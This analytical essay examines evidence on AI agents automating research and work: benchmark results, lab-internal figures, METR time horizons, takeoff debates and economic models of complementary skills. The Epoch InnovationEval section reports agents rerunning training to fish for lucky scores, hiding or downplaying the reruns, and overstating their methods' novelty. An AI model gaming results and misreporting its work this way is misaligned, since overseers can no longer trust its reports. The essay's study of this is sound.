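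A developer can use the same checker in training to reward correct proofs without a person reading them. A check doesn't have to be automatic, though. Nine people read the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, and mathematicians largely agree on what makes a proof valid.

### Research tasks at OpenAI and Google

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research can be done by agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

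The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

Ease of checking alone doesn't explain the difference, since an engineer can test serving code by comparing its outputs with the old version's and measuring its speed. The low score may instead reflect how hard it is to change a large, specialised system without breaking or slowing it. An agent can learn from a check that it has failed, but it still needs the skill to succeed.

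An earlier post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), describes how the company measured success up to July. An AI agent classified each task by how long it would take a person and whether the attempt had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. These may well be the cases where success is hardest to judge, so leaving them out could make the agents look more reliable than they are. Another reason for caution about these results is that the Remote Labor Index's automated judge accepted far too many deliverables.

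In the same September post, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, a person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group. An agent can therefore be useful on tasks that are too long for it to finish alone.

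Use of the agents has grown quickly. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. The median researcher then used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and $2,400 a day in the November figures. Some of the gains are easy to see. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. When an agent fixes an experiment, the researcher soon finds out whether the fix worked.

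Google DeepMind's figures show a similar reliance on people. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company found no significant speed-up in its overall AI progress. But The News International reported that in an interview published on 29 November, senior executive Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains.

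### Inventing a training method

In October, Epoch AI tested whether a model could make a research discovery comparable to a recent human one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, InnovationEval. An agent must invent a way to improve a language model after its initial training and beat a strong existing method. The human benchmark was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

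GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each received 3,000 hours of GPU time but no internet access, and had to propose ideas, write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next.

Only Sol improved on the existing method. On a generous reading, it achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. When Epoch compared the methods at similar training times and excluded the parts that broke the task's limits, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seemed to come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

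Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. When the agents stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from random variation. If a useless method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will typically beat the method's true average by about 1.5 points, although nothing has improved. According to their records, both agents recognised this problem and went ahead anyway. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", a checkpoint being a saved version of the model during training.

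Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol did not mention them. Both presented their methods as newer than they were. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was intentional cheating and how much was confusion, but either way people had to check each result. The agents did have a numerical score in this test, but it was so noisy that they could mistake luck for progress or present it as progress.

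Knowing more about the idea helped the models, but they still had trouble carrying it out. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch was finishing the study, and both showed signs of having memorised details of SDPO. Astra rebuilt part of the method and got the highest score, without acknowledging where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several bad experiments. Neither matched the original result, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the text of the paper.

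### Two research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed the numerical target. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and asked an agent to write its own paper on each. The agent could not look up the original findings. The researchers who had written the original papers, after months of work on the same questions, then reviewed the agent's papers.

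The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days for each paper, $3,000 to spend on its reasoning, and additional money for experiments. It completed all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections.

| | First paper | Second paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, out of 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity, out of 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Significance, out of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Originality, out of 4 | 3 | 2 |
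| Overall, out of 6 | 2 | 1 |

The agent understood the questions, and its first ideas closely resembled those of the human authors. It then tested them on small datasets it had picked by hand or made up, and treated the negative results as important findings. A test on a small dataset can easily miss a real effect, so a negative result is weak evidence that the idea was wrong. In both runs, the agent abandoned its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. It finished with hours left and more than half of its reasoning budget unused. Both papers also broke the conference's technical requirements.

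Better criticism would not have been enough. The agent sent its drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. They found many of the faults that the human authors later raised, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats. When Lean rejects a proof, it identifies the step that fails, but a reviewer who says the evidence can't answer the question may be asking for a new experiment, and the agent has to work out which one.

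Human reviewers are also less reliable than a proof checker. In two experiments, NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of them, and a fresh round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Kirgis and colleagues therefore had the original authors review the AI-written papers, but these authors knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach.

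Two papers are also a very small sample. When the team repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding scaffold, nearly all the same faults appeared, so they probably weren't specific to one model or scaffold. The study can't show how the stronger models released since then would do.

### METR's longer tasks and tests of judgement

On 20 November, METR published a broader set of measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The paper updates the time-horizon chart with tasks that would take people much longer than the original ones, and adds open-ended tasks.

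Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks the leading models can finish, measured in human working time, is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with about sevenfold at METR's earlier estimate of a doubling every 131 days. Most of the human times for the new collection of tasks are estimates, because paying skilled people to spend a week on each task would be slow and expensive.

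This progress has surprised people who follow the measurements closely. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By March, she thought this prediction was much too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once, though only four reliably. Her new guess was that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. A horizon of a working week is far above her first estimate and well below her second, although the tasks have changed since.

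She also suggested that very long software projects may be easier than their length implies because, unlike debugging one failed test, a six-month project can usually be divided into smaller pieces of work. If agents can handle two-week tasks, one agent might divide the project and others might complete the parts. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, since dividing a project well can itself take months and requires understanding the whole.

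Models did worse on METR's tests of judgement. In one, they had to design new tests of AI that METR's researchers could use in their work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

Designing a good test resembles much of the work that researchers still do themselves. A program can confirm that the test runs, but somebody has to judge whether it measures something important, whether a model could pass it by taking a shortcut, and whether the results would change anyone's mind. For the philosophical arguments, METR could compare the models' scores with people's, but no procedure like Lean's can prove a score correct.

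The models are improving here too. A year earlier, METR rated their test designs "clearly below the bar", whereas it rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". METR still did not consider any of the designs good enough to use. It has only a few tasks of this kind, so it can't yet estimate how fast models are improving at them.

### How much of the difference comes from the check

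Mathematics and AI research differ in more than whether a reliable check exists. Developers have trained models heavily on mathematics and code, partly because programs can grade the answers. Models can also learn from a huge published record of proofs, while AI researchers seldom publish their failed experiments or explain why they dropped an idea. A reliable check may therefore help a model mainly by making good training possible, before it attempts a new problem.

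The evidence from the two fields also differs. A company can try many famous mathematical problems and announce only the ones it solves, so a list of successes doesn't reveal the success rate. OpenAI's 46% figure covers ordinary requests and counts the failures. Solving one famous problem in a hundred would be a great achievement in mathematics, but an agent that completed only 1% of its routine work would be too unreliable to delegate to.

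Comparisons within AI research avoid some of these problems. Kirgis and colleagues list projects in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed measure, such as how quickly a small language model can be trained, or how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. These tasks require knowledge and programming skills similar to those needed for the open-ended projects. The agents did much better when somebody had already chosen the question and a program could score every attempt.

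Even this comparison is imperfect, because the open-ended projects may have been harder. Epoch's agents had a score and still failed to invent a good method, and OpenAI's agents did badly on serving code that engineers can test. A clear target seems to help most when an agent can reach it by trying many variations and keeping what works, and less when the agent needs a new idea or its measurements are noisy. A cleaner experiment would give the same model the same unsolved problems with and without a checker.

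### Shorter horizons inside the companies

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), author and investor Ramez Naam compares benchmark results with OpenAI's and Google's figures for real work. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's for comparable models. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios are 111 and 114.

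Naam also estimates that the leading models' 80% horizon on METR's scale was 26.7 hours at the start of September. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. Faisal gives an adjusted figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI.

OpenAI's headline result supports a number of this size. If a typical task in its two-to-four-hour group takes about 2 hours 50 minutes, and success falls with task length as steeply as on METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6, a 46% success rate implies a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 10 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. The calculation depends on the assumed curve, but it shows that agents can complete almost half of such tasks and still have an 80% horizon of only minutes.

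Errors in METR's human times are probably too small to explain the gap. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would make the horizons 28% to 47% longer, which would widen the gap. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

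However, the two kinds of horizon may measure different things. METR times people who are new to a project, while a researcher at OpenAI knows the code and might do the same task much faster. A task that counts as several hours on METR's scale could therefore take less than an hour inside the company. Real requests may also be vague, depend on unwritten knowledge or turn out to be impossible. Naam discusses this last objection and also the objection that Anthropic, which has published less detailed data, may be further ahead.

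Based on OpenAI's 80% figures from June to October, Naam also argues that the internal horizon is growing far more slowly than the benchmarks suggest. But on the same assumed curve as before, the rise from 23% to 46% between March and October corresponds to a nearly sixfold increase in the 50% horizon, or about threefold on a steeper curve. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months implies a little under fourfold growth over the same seven months, so the internal and benchmark horizons could be growing at similar rates even though their levels are far apart.

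Both findings could be right. Much of the improvement may have come before June, or agents may have improved more on long tasks than in reliability on short ones. Researchers may also have started giving agents harder work, which would hide some of the progress.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the strongest evidence that these weaknesses are not holding back AI research. METR, which had access to internal data and interviewed staff, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI's help with the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), by the AI newsletter writer Mowshowitz, gives the estimate's margin of error as roughly 1.3 to three times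 the earlier rate. METR also found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

Outsiders can't fully assess these conclusions. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Mowshowitz notes that the acceleration is much clearer when the data include models Anthropic has not released.

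A doubling of overall progress would require a much larger increase in researchers' productivity, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Cotra did not work on the assessment or see the redacted material. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. If the growth in computing power stays the same, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. Let a be the usual contribution of algorithms and c that of computing power. The required speed-up k satisfies

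k × a + c = 2 × (a + c)

so k = 2 + c/a. If computing power contributes between half as much as algorithms and as much as them, k is between 2.5 and 3. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration is due to AI, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and only labour increases, doubling research output takes four times as much effective labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra puts today's figure at about ten, because the easiest discoveries are made first and each new one takes more work. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive.

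These figures are uncertain. If labour had a weight of 0.7 and computing power 0.3, the required increase would be only about three- to fivefold. Self-reports are weak evidence, since the developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. But METR's estimate of a doubling doesn't depend on Cotra's calculation.

Agents can speed up research despite their failures in the tests by Epoch and by Kirgis and colleagues, because those tests required an agent to carry out a whole project alone. At Anthropic, people and agents work together. At OpenAI, high-level planning still made up a minimal share of what coding agents wrote in August, and people set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. If researchers choose good questions, agents can help by writing code, running experiments and fixing failures, even if the agents would have chosen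 bad questions themselves.

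## What the cases share: complementary skills and gradual progress

AI agents ran into different obstacles in different kinds of work, which suggests that they lacked more than one thing. Longer deliberation removed some of these obstacles but barely affected others.

| Work | What was missing | Did deliberation help? | What supplied the rest | Still a limit in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance projects | Skill with professional software, and an eye for bad work | Unclear | Newer models, better software, more time, a critic | Yes. The best published automation rate is 15.8% |
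| Factual questions | Facts, and awareness of lacking them | A little | Web search, and training that discourages guessing | Less for published facts, still for unwritten ones |
| Software patches | Checks that cover more than the tests do | Partly | Better models and human reviewers | Yes, and review has become a bottleneck |
| Incomplete instructions | The client's unstated wishes | Very little | Questions to the client | Yes, though agents cope better with code |
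| Running a shop | A reliable picture of what had happened | Unclear | Newer models, tools and procedures | Less in simulations, but agents still don't learn on the job |
| Long chains of steps | Accuracy at each step | Yes, a great deal | Repairing errors and splitting up jobs | Less at 50% success, still at 98% |
| Mathematical proofs | Long arguments without a mistake | Yes | Proof checkers and expert referees | Much less for well-stated problems |
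| Open-ended AI research | Good questions and sound judgement of results | Not enough | People who set the direction | Yes, when agents work alone |

The obstacles overlap. Agents couldn't reliably tell good work from bad in freelance projects, software or AI research, and agents running shops misjudged whether a delivery had arrived. Unwritten knowledge was a problem for factual questions, software projects and clients' briefs. The eight rows therefore aren't eight independent pieces of evidence against the missing-piece argument. A large improvement in verification alone would probably help with at least four of the rows.

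### Why usefulness might grow gradually

The idea that AI would become useful gradually is older than reasoning models. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reviews the arguments for a sudden jump and finds none of them convincing, though it treats the question as open. It measures the size of a jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. AI Impacts had verified only about five cases in the history of technology where a single advance equaled more than roughly ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

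One argument for a jump is based on what AI Impacts calls uneven skills. A machine can replace a person only when it is good enough at every part of a job, and by then it will be far better than the person at some parts. For example, self-driving cars might be much better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough to allow on the road, so bicycle safety could improve suddenly when they arrive.

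AI Impacts replies that a machine rarely has to replace a person all at once. Drivers have used computers to find their way for years, so self-driving cars won't suddenly improve navigation. People supply the skills that the machine lacks, and much of the value comes before full automation. But this doesn't work for every skill. If a computer reacts quickly but can't steer safely, a human driver can't make use of its quick reactions.

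Another argument is that steady technical progress can suddenly make a technology much more useful, as when a slightly better boat can reach the next island. AI Impacts answers with an imaginary gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel at 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. The gun's speed might jump, but the extra cost would offset most of the gain in usefulness, so its value for money would not jump.

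That answer seems to assume that manufacturers know where the threshold is. *Missing gear for intelligence*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, questions that assumption. Developers of AI agents often didn't know which skill was holding the models back, so they couldn't simply spend more on the right one.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a broader case for gradual progress in a 2018 essay on "takeoff speeds", meaning how fast AI would go from modest effects to transforming the world. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that would change the world almost as much. He predicted that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) reproduce and debate many of the essay's passages.

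Gradual progress in this sense can still be very fast. An economy that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy ever has. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down. The researcher Tom Davidson estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them.

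### Nineteen insights out of twenty

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that advanced AI could be catastrophic, disputed the inference that a slightly worse AI would have almost the same impact. He wrote that an earlier system might contain 19 of the 20 critical insights behind a later one without having 95% of its intelligence, let alone 95% of its effect. He pointed out that AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, added little to existing AI techniques but broke the trend in Go performance. He also knew of no cryptocurrency that had used 95% of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and handled a tenth as many transactions.

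Two nuclear reactors can be almost identical in design, yet only one sustains a chain reaction. Each generation of neutrons produces the next, and the multiplication factor is the size of each generation divided by the size of the one before. With a factor of 0.999, the neutron population shrinks to less than a 20,000th of its original size after 10,000 generations. With a factor of 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold over the same number of generations. Yudkowsky thought an AI that improves itself might cross a similar threshold.

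The two men also disagreed about what the large gap in achievement between chimpanzees and humans, whose brains are similar, implies for AI. Christiano thought it was weak evidence about AI, because evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas developers try to make every model as useful as possible. Yudkowsky replied that it still shows that a fairly small change in design can produce a mind able to master far more subjects.

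Yudkowsky's examples show that an almost complete set of ingredients can be nearly worthless. They don't show how often this happens, because he picked famous successes. In his examples, nothing else could replace the missing ingredient, such as the part of a human brain that a chimpanzee lacks. Many AI models are different because something else can supply the skill they lack. For example, a person can review the work of an agent that can't judge its own. How suddenly AI becomes useful therefore depends partly on whether anything else can stand in for the missing skill, and at what cost.

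### When skills multiply

Economists have studied similar questions about production. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models work in which a mistake in any one of several tasks damages the whole product. The title refers to the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

In its simplest form, the model gives each skill a quality q between 0 and 1 and multiplies them:

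output = q₁ × q₂ × q₃ × q₄ × q₅

Suppose the five skills are reasoning, knowledge, verification, memory and finding out what the client wants.

| Quality of the other four skills | Output with reasoning at 0.5 | Output with reasoning at 1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.41 |

Perfecting the model's reasoning doubles output in both rows, but it adds more than three times as much output when the other skills are strong. If output is the share of jobs a client would accept, perfect reasoning raises the weaker model's share from about one in eight to one in four, and the stronger model's from two in five to four in five. Four in five may be enough for the client to start delegating routinely.

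The order of the improvements therefore affects how much each one seems to matter. Suppose a developer perfects a model's reasoning and also raises the other four skills from 0.7 to 0.95. Output rises from 0.12 to 0.81 in either order. If reasoning improves first, it appears to contribute only 0.12 and the other skills 0.57. If it improves last, it appears to contribute 0.41 and the others 0.29. The small effect of the first reasoning models on finished jobs is therefore weak evidence that reasoning was unimportant. Later gains in software skills or judgement may have added more to output because reasoning had already improved.

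Multiplication also produces a late rise when every skill improves steadily.

| Quality of each of the five skills | Output |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% |
| 0.6 | 8% |
| 0.7 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 59% |
| 1 | 100% |

If several skills improved steadily together, a test of any one of them would show the same gain at each step, while the share of acceptable jobs would stay low and then climb quickly. Results on the Remote Labor Index so far resemble the early part of that curve. The best automation rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in nine months. This would happen if each job required five independent skills and the success rate on each skill rose from about 48% to 69%, with no breakthrough in any of them. But a single weak skill could also explain the scores, because if the other four were already perfect, raising the fifth from 2.5% to 15.8% would produce the same result.

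Kremer also showed that in this model the workers who make the fewest mistakes end up working together, since a careful worker is most valuable when colleagues don't ruin the result. Agents might similarly be most valuable to skilled people. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic use agents heavily, which fits this idea, but the slowdown among experienced developers in METR's first trial does not.

### When one skill has no upper limit

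In Kremer's model, quality can't exceed 1, so a model whose reasoning starts at 0.5 can at most double its output by improving it. Economists use another formula for inputs that can grow without limit. With five inputs of equal weight, it is

output = [(x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + x₃ʳ + x₄ʳ + x₅ʳ) / 5]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. When it is below 1, the inputs are complements, and the scarcest ones, called weak links, hold back the total. At σ = ½, r is −1 and the formula becomes

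output = 5 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + 1/x₃ + 1/x₄ + 1/x₅)

If all five inputs are 1, output is 1. If reasoning becomes unlimited while the other inputs stay at 1, its term falls to zero and output rises to only 5/4, a gain of 25%.

| Skills that become unlimited | Output with σ = 0.5 | Output with σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One | 1.25 | 1.10 |
| Two | 1.67 | 1.24 |
| Three | 2.5 | 1.48 |
| Four | 5 | 1.99 |
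| All five | Unlimited | Unlimited |

The same arithmetic supports both Christiano and Yudkowsky. The first skill to become unlimited adds very little, which counts against the expectation that reasoning alone would create autonomous workers. But each further skill adds more than the one before, and the last one removes the limit. Extrapolating from the first three rows would therefore badly underestimate the gains that follow.

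Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply this kind of formula to the tasks that make up an economy and use 0.3 as their baseline elasticity. Part of their evidence is that the share of income businesses pay for computing fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, even though a computer chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s. If computing could easily substitute for everything else, that share should have grown.

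Jones and Tonetti also estimated that if American businesses had kept improving their machines since 1950 but never used them for new tasks, the economy would have lost 87% of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023. Most of the benefit came from extending machines to more tasks, where they could keep improving, rather than from improving them at tasks they already did. By analogy, a model that keeps getting better at mathematics may do less for the economy than one that becomes adequate at checking its own work.

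In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth speeds up as automation makes further automation easier. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, but only once machines take over the last weak links. The paper is preliminary, and its estimates rest partly on asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks businesses had automated in each period, a step they call "heroic".

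Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives an example of a weak link. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while bringing some of its dangers forward, because a chain works only if every link holds and breaking one is enough to do harm. An AI that is superhuman only at software could therefore help someone attack the financial system long before it could run a bank.

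A single elasticity can't describe all the cases, because reasoning was a good remedy for slips in long calculations but is a very poor substitute for missing facts or instructions. With an elasticity above 1, the formula lets unlimited reasoning make up for every other weakness, which would be an extreme version of the missing-piece argument. The economic model of AI automation introduced in *GATE* (2025) has the same weakness, since it uses a single, constant measure of how human and AI labour complement each other. The paper acknowledges that this is "quite simplified" and that the real pattern probably varies and changes over time.

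### When people cover the gaps

These calculations describe an agent working alone, but a person working with it can make up for its weaker skills. If a model with perfect reasoning scores 0.7 on each of the other four skills, its output is 0.24 alone and 0.81 with a person who brings those four skills up to 0.95. This may be part of why research has sped up at Anthropic, where people and agents work together.

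Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, add that the person's time is limited. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the rest and do them better. Suppose someone divides ten hours equally among five tasks, the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and the result is the product of the five qualities, 2⁵ = 32. If a machine does one task as well as the person did, the person can spend 2.5 hours on each of the others, and the result rises to 2 × 2.5⁴, or about 78. Even a machine half as good as the person raises it to about 39.

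A mediocre machine can be useful as long as a person does the rest. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents and can think harder about strategy. The title comes from a remark by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the other 10%.

If that 10% still takes the lawyer an hour of what used to be a ten-hour job, the lawyer can handle ten times as many cases. At 99% automation, the lawyer could handle a hundred times as many, and at 100% the lawyer's time would no longer be a limit. The remaining human work keeps becoming more valuable until it is unnecessary, so Gans warns that the effect on wages is hard to predict once full automation looks credible.

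People have to spend time to make up for what an agent can't do, and this makes some changes abrupt. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a series of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or have an AI do several in a row and check only the final output. Suppose a job has five steps that each take a person 30 minutes. Briefing the AI and checking the result takes 20 minutes per attempt, however many steps it covers, and the person repeats the attempt until it succeeds. If the AI gets each step right with probability p, a chain of n steps takes an average of 20/pⁿ minutes of the person's time.

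| Step accuracy | Cheapest arrangement | Person's time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Everything by hand | 150 minutes |
| 60% | Two chains of two steps, and one step by hand | 141 minutes |
| 70% | A chain of two steps and a chain of three | 99 minutes |
| 80% | One chain of five steps | 61 minutes |
| 90% | One chain of five steps | 34 minutes |

Up to about 58% accuracy, improving the AI changes nothing, because working by hand is still faster. At 60%, using the AI for a single step takes 33 minutes instead of 30, but using it for two steps in a row takes 56 instead of 60. The person can then reorganise the whole job around longer chains of AI steps. The example assumes that the person can spot any error in the final output, which reviewers of software and freelance work have found difficult.

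Demirer and colleagues found some support for the model in data on occupations and on how people use Anthropic's Claude. The steps that people gave to AI tended to come one after another. Workers used AI for fewer of the suitable steps in occupations where those steps were scattered through the workflow. But the study relied on a GPT model's guess at the order of the steps in each occupation, so the evidence is only suggestive.

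Complementary skills make the early improvements look small and the last ones look large, so they don't guarantee gradual progress. Usefulness grows gradually if people can cover the remaining gaps at a reasonable cost. It can also do so across the economy if different jobs lose their last bottleneck at different times. A company might find that an agent suddenly becomes good enough to do its bookkeeping, but if the same happens with design work a year later and legal research the year after, total usefulness will rise fairly smoothly. A sudden change across the economy would require many jobs to depend on the same missing skill, with no affordable way for people to supply it.

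### How people supervise deployed agents

People covered the gaps in most of the agents that companies were using in 2025. Pan and colleagues, cited in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 306 practitioners and included 20 detailed case studies. They found that 68% of deployed agents carried out at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74% depended mainly on people to evaluate them. The practitioners named reliability as their biggest challenge and had deliberately limited what their agents could do alone.

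The limit makes sense if errors compound. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has a 60% chance of completing ten steps without an error, but only a 0.6% chance of completing 100. If someone checks the work every ten steps and has the agent redo any faulty part, the agent needs fewer than two attempts per part on average, and the job becomes feasible. Companies could therefore profit from agents that were far from autonomous, as AI Impacts had expected.

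But the survey is a year old, so it can't show how long today's agents run before somebody steps in. OpenAI's newer figures suggest that agents now run longer but still often need help.

Ritchie and colleagues at Surge AI, which builds training environments for agents, also tested whether fixing one weakness exposes the next. They gave models 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated shop for computer parts. Even the best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of them. The researchers sorted the failures into five levels, from using tools to common sense.

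| Level | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Using tools | Entering "gold", a loyalty tier, as a customer's ID |
| Planning | Searching orders by product name without first finding the product's ID |
| Adapting | Reporting that the shop has no cards by "Vortex Labs", which the database spells "VortexLabs" |
| Staying grounded | Searching for orders from 2024 when the task says 2025 |
| Common sense | Missing that a customer who wants a refund for a package that has arrived is making a return |

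Weaker models failed mostly at using tools and planning. Stronger models had largely mastered these skills and failed more often at staying grounded and using common sense. Both kinds of model may have lacked common sense, but the weaker ones seldom got far enough for it to matter. One weakness can hide another in this way, which helps explain why developers found it hard to say in advance what was missing.

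The pattern is clearer in the examples than in the numbers, because the paper doesn't report how many failures occurred at each level. Ritchie and colleagues also caution that models don't master the levels strictly in order. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, worked around the misspelt brand name but invented a customer's email address in another task.

The cases also suggest that bottlenecks ease at different times. Some models had almost mastered simple factual questions by September 2025, and the leading ones could keep a simulated shop going for a year by September 2026, but none could design an AI test good enough for METR in November. The record so far fits gradual progress in the sense that no single advance made agents useful everywhere at once, but the rise in the Remote Labor Index shows that progress hasn't been slow.

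### Organisations as the bottleneck

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how fast society changes will depend more on the speed of human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*.

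Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risks to patients. The researchers treat such bottlenecks as problems to work on, for example by asking whether computer simulation could replace part of the testing. They have founded a research organisation to study questions like this, so they have a professional stake in the answer.

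Some historical evidence supports this. AT&T took nearly a century to automate telephone switching because the operators' work was tied to almost everything else the company did, so it had to adapt to the machines as well as build them. The growing backlog of code review in software is a modern example.

Organisational limits can't explain the failures in controlled tests, though. Agents failed most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, where there were no regulators or company politics in the way. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge limits in the models too, describing a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones.

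Organisational change is probably best understood as another complementary input. If the inputs are multiplied, a model with five perfect skills still produces only 30% of the maximum output in a company that can use only 30% of its work. Adoption can be very fast where staff understand the tools and face few obstacles, as it was among OpenAI's researchers. Few hospitals or law firms could change so quickly, and a better model alone would not make them change faster.

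Yudkowsky also expected institutions to slow AI down. He noted in 2021 that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy took up the rest of the time. Faster design would therefore change little, and economic output might stay on trend until an AI was powerful enough to bypass the institutions. Kapoor and colleagues instead see the delay as time for society to adapt. Years of modest growth would fit both views, so economic statistics alone can't settle which is right.

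### One kind of training behind many gains

Another possibility is that the training behind reasoning models eased most of the other limits, but with a delay. On this reading, reinforcement learning mattered more than how long a model thinks when someone uses it, and forecasters were mistaken to focus on thinking time. Developers first applied reinforcement learning mainly to mathematics and code. Once they had built suitable practice tasks, they could also use it to teach a model to search, operate software or ask a client questions.

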